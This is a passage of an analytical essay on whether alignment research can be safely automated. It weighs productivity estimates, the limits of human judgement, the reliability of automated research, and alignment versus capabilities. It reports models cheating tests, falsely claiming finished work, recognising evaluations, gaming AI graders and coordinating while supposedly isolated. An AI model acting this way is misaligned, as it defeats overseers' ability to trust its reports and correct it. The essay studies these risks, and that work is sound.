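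McAleese's claim about sub-tasks has therefore held up, though the sub-tasks AI can do are now much bigger than his example of generating proofs. An agent can now read the literature, choose a method, run the experiment and write it up, if someone supplies a good test. His stronger claim, that alignment research as a whole needs an AI with general human-level ability, remains untested. The failures show that 2026 models can't do the whole job, but a later model might do it while still lacking other human abilities.

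### How much faster do alignment teams work?

Leike describes everyday work on Anthropic's alignment team in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Claude writes almost all the research code, which people mostly wrote by hand in early 2025. It also runs standard experiments mostly on its own, audits other models for bad behavior, and does most of the transcript reading. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models have passed the brainstorming interview that the team gives job applicants.

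Leike also reports that the team spent much of 2025 trying to make scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He thinks automation can go ahead anyway, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and agents can make up for poor "taste" (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) by trying many ideas and filtering the results.

A footnote in the essay gives the only figure for the team's overall gain. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools. If 90 people with AI do as much as 100 without it, each does about 1.1 times as much work, and if 75 people can match the 100, each does about 1.3 times as much.

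This conversion assumes that output rises in proportion to headcount and that the managers named the most staff they would give up. If they would have given up more, the real gain was larger. But they may have imagined losing their least productive people, or thought that output depended on compute as much as on staff. In either case, losing a quarter of the team would reduce its output by less than a quarter, and the real gain was smaller.

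Even a 1.3-times speedup is surprisingly low for a team that uses AI to write almost all its code. It means the tools saved about a quarter of the team's working time. Either coding had not been most of the job, or people spent many of the saved hours directing and checking Claude.

Researchers who estimated their own gains gave higher numbers. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes METR's Hjalmar Wijk on Anthropic's report for the same model, in which heavy users estimated a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. Wijk suspected these estimates were inflated. Speed also differs from value, since a task can go much faster without the team getting much more of what it values. METR (2026) now asks about the two separately in its surveys.

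The newer evidence points to larger gains, at least for AI research in general:

- Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in July 2026, argued that this implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions.
- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training script. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. That is a 1.8-fold gain over an earlier AI model, so the gain over working without AI is probably larger, though only for one easily measured task.
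- Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

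McAleese's limit of about a doubling in output is consistent with the managers' poll. It looks too low for AI research at Anthropic in late 2026, and much too low for searches like the August one, where agents did work that would have taken people months. None of the newer figures is specific to alignment teams, so it is unknown whether those teams' overall output has more than doubled.

### The limit set by human judgement

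Leike writes that decisions based on taste take up "only a very small fraction" of the time his team spends on research. He gives no number, but suppose it is 5%, that AI can't do this part, and that everything else becomes instant. By Amdahl's law, research could then go at most 1/0.05 = 20 times as fast.

That would be a very large gain, but far short of the 100 to 1,000 times Leike wanted in 2023. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would spend 100 of them on judgement if 95% of the work were automated, 20 at Leike's lower target of 99%, and two at 99.9%. A team of 25 working 20 times as fast would do just under ten years of research a week, about a hundredth of the thousand years Leike had mentioned.

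Human judgement may already make up less than 5% of the work by some measures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That figure counts decisions rather than hours, and choosing one research question can take weeks of thought and determine whether hundreds of smaller decisions were worth making.

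The limit of 20 also assumes that extra experiments can't replace good judgement. The model behind Kwa's estimate, set out by METR (2026), relaxes this assumption for coding and other work. Applied to automated work and judgement, it gives

speed-up = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that automatable work took before AI, g is how much faster AI makes that work, and σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can replace the other. With σ at 0, neither can replace the other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. In that case, if β is 95%, the overall speedup can't exceed 20 times, however large g is. With σ at 0.5, the limit rises to 400 times. METR tested a range of values because nobody knows the right one for AI research.

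Leike's hope of compensating for poor taste by trying lots of ideas depends on σ being well above zero. This approach worked in Anthropic's two experiments, where every idea got a score within hours, but not for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Those agents stopped with over half their model budget unspent, even though their papers had not met their own standard for success.

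## Can the results be trusted, and do they help safety more than capabilities?

For McAleese's plan to work, agents must be able to do the research, people must get reliable feedback on it, the automated researcher must be easier to align than a superintelligence, and alignment must advance faster than capabilities.

### How honest research could mislead

McAleese worried that a deceptive AI could break the feedback loop. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it could break even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They start from a plan much like McAleese's bootstrapping. In each round, AI agents and their human colleagues estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy that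 generation, which then helps to assess the next.

The danger is an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system.
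2. That judgement is a fuzzy task of an especially hard kind. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since almost anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus. On this one, human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on human judgements will pick up the flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss the resulting errors.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and special relativity made them give it up. In alignment, an error might come to light only after developers have deployed a misaligned AI.

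Human alignment research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make them worse. Training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Automation will also produce far more research to review, and some of it may rest on arguments nobody can follow.

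Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes cut the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

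Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten is then 0.2 + 0.8/1,024, or about 0.201, and

P(scheming, given ten passes) = 0.201 / (0.201 + 1) ≈ 17%

Ninety more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at 17%. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, developers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

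Bowkis and colleagues show how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is. Their evidence from current models also consists of errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results suggest that agents produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but they aren't evidence that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing that directly by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with AI help.

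Feedback also works reasonably well for today's systems. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that current failures are more or less fine because the industry has learned to observe and work on them. But he thinks alignment techniques need to improve before AI systems build large parts of their successors.

### How well can experts judge safety research?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% for the judgements in which they reported strong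 confidence.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experts would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, which is narrowly better than chance. No other model clearly beat chance.

Some of the models' problems look fixable. They put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

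Models released after Fable 5, such as Anthropic's Opus 5, scored lower. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. A model can be very capable at other work and still have poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's November model, Astra 6.2, as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is a bad trait in a researcher whose work other AIs check.

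TASTE measures agreement with experts, and the experts could be wrong, because nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More time would probably have prevented some of the 17% of disagreements that arose because someone had misread the proposal. It would have helped less with the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

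Careful checking also takes a lot of time. In McAleese's example of a paper that takes 100 hours to write, spending ten hours on checking instead of one cuts the speed-up from 100 times to 10. If two experts each spend ten hours checking, which seems sensible when experts disagree this often, the speed-up falls to five times. AI reviewers could save much of that time by screening out bad papers, but the TASTE results suggest they aren't ready to. They might do better on finished papers, which give a reviewer more information than proposals do.

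### Making the research easier to check

Leike accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests making progress measurable wherever possible. Researchers can already measure progress in scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training with the performance gap recovered (PGR). For finished models, they have automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. For other work, Leike would write a scoring guide and refine it until it was hard to game. He would also have agents replicate their most interesting results many times.

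He also thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level model should be able to as well.

Deciding whether a measure is good takes the kind of judgement Leike wants to avoid. He calls automated auditing the best alignment measure available but "very imperfect". Agents can't yet take over that decision. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

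Replication catches lucky results, but not an assumption that every copy of the model shares. A commenter on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that relying on one model, or a few similar ones, removes this protection. The commenter added that fuzzy judgements run through the whole research process, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't check them separately. Using models from several companies would help a little, but those models are trained on much of the same text.

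The suggestion that people read the work is more convincing, but it doesn't scale to the thousand years of research a week that Leike wanted in 2023. If a year of research is 2,000 hours and a paper takes 100, that would be 20,000 papers a week, or 800 for each member of a team of 25. People could follow any given paper but not the research as a whole.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof. Carlsmith suggests that AI could do a huge amount of this work first, and that people could use the results to help safely automate the rest.

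Anthropic's August study, in which agents reduced ten measurable failures, is good evidence for the first step of Carlsmith's plan. The second step is still untested, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The plan is weakest at the move from the first step to the second, because developers need a way to know whether success on checkable work has made the AI good at work that is harder to check.

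Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to get trustworthy results from agents, and both have gaps. Developers could train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, training on them won't teach the agent to measure it well either. Developers could also use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. Experts may still disagree about some of the easier questions, and current methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on the same assumptions.

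They also suggest practising on fuzzy tasks with known answers, such as finished research that the agents haven't seen, or questions that experts can judge but novices can't. This would let developers measure how well skills carry over, at least for questions that people have already answered. Carlsmith's plan needs this kind of measurement.

### Is the researcher itself aligned?

McAleese thought an automated researcher would be easier to align than a superintelligence because it could be less capable and would have a narrower goal. METR's work on Anthropic's models is relevant to the first reason. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of mid-July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which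 METR published in October. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

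This supports McAleese's view that less capable systems are safer. It is also a problem for bootstrapping, because each round makes the AI researcher more capable and so weakens the main reason for thinking it safe. Alignment training and safeguards would have to compensate, and METR did not find the evidence for them strong enough.

The risk report also shows how shared assumptions could cause problems in practice. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of current ones. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, both reasons are weaker. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so a model already has a small role in judging whether Anthropic's models are safe.

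Leike is more optimistic about alignment training. He reports that simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of harmful behavior by agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice it was being tested, and the model became less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike therefore thinks test awareness explains little of the improvement. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce.

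McAleese's other reason, the narrower goal, has mostly stopped applying because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is relying on a system built only to solve alignment. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were copies of its general-purpose models, and OpenAI hopes one general automated AI researcher will also do alignment research.

McAleese also suggested running many human-level copies, and told a commenter that he wasn't very worried about new dangers from this. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and coordinated with each other. So developers can't assume that copies will stay separate or act as independent checks. The finding doesn't refute McAleese's claim that more copies do more work but not qualitatively better work. But the commenter was worried about what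 many copies might do together, and that risk doesn't depend on their being smarter than a single copy.

### Is alignment gaining on capabilities?

McAleese hoped automation would lead to differential technological development, speeding up alignment more than AGI. In his example, alignment and AGI would each take ten years. If automation cut only alignment to one year, developers would have a solution nine years before they needed it, but they would gain no lead if it cut AGI to one year as well.

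In this example, the doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic would bring AGI forward from ten years away to five, so alignment research would also have to double its speed to keep up. The poll of Anthropic's alignment managers implied a speedup of only 1.1 to 1.3 times. At that rate, solving alignment would take about eight to nine years, so it would come three or four years after AGI.

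That calculation is only an illustration. The poll is a year older than METR's estimate and compares work with AI to work without it, while METR compares two periods in which developers already used AI. METR's figure is also uncertain, since METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Automation may benefit capabilities more than safety. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, while a serious alignment failure may be permanent. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. The August study shows that a good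 deal of alignment work can have clear scores too, so the gap may be smaller there.

As a precaution, McAleese suggested keeping the automated researcher away from people building stronger AI. That is difficult when the same general model does both alignment and capabilities research, and automated capabilities research is already well under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

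Developers can also help alignment catch up by slowing capabilities down. Carlsmith argues in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that if AI speeds up capabilities while safety depends on slow human labor, developers will have to slow capabilities a lot or let safety fall behind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents.

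There is no measure of alignment progress comparable to METR's estimate for capabilities. Leike's audits show clear improvement during 2025, but they measure how well current models behave, not how close researchers are to aligning much stronger ones. Once a model's rate of bad behavior is near zero, the score has little room to improve. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. PGR has a fixed scale and works in several areas of research, but it shows only how well a method did in a particular experiment.

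A more useful measure would be how much more capable a model can be than its supervisors before their checks stop working. Researchers could plant hidden misalignment in increasingly capable models and record how often less capable auditors find it. If the auditors could find it across a larger gap in ability each year, that would be evidence of progress on the problem McAleese wanted automation to solve, although only for the kinds of misalignment that researchers know how to plant.
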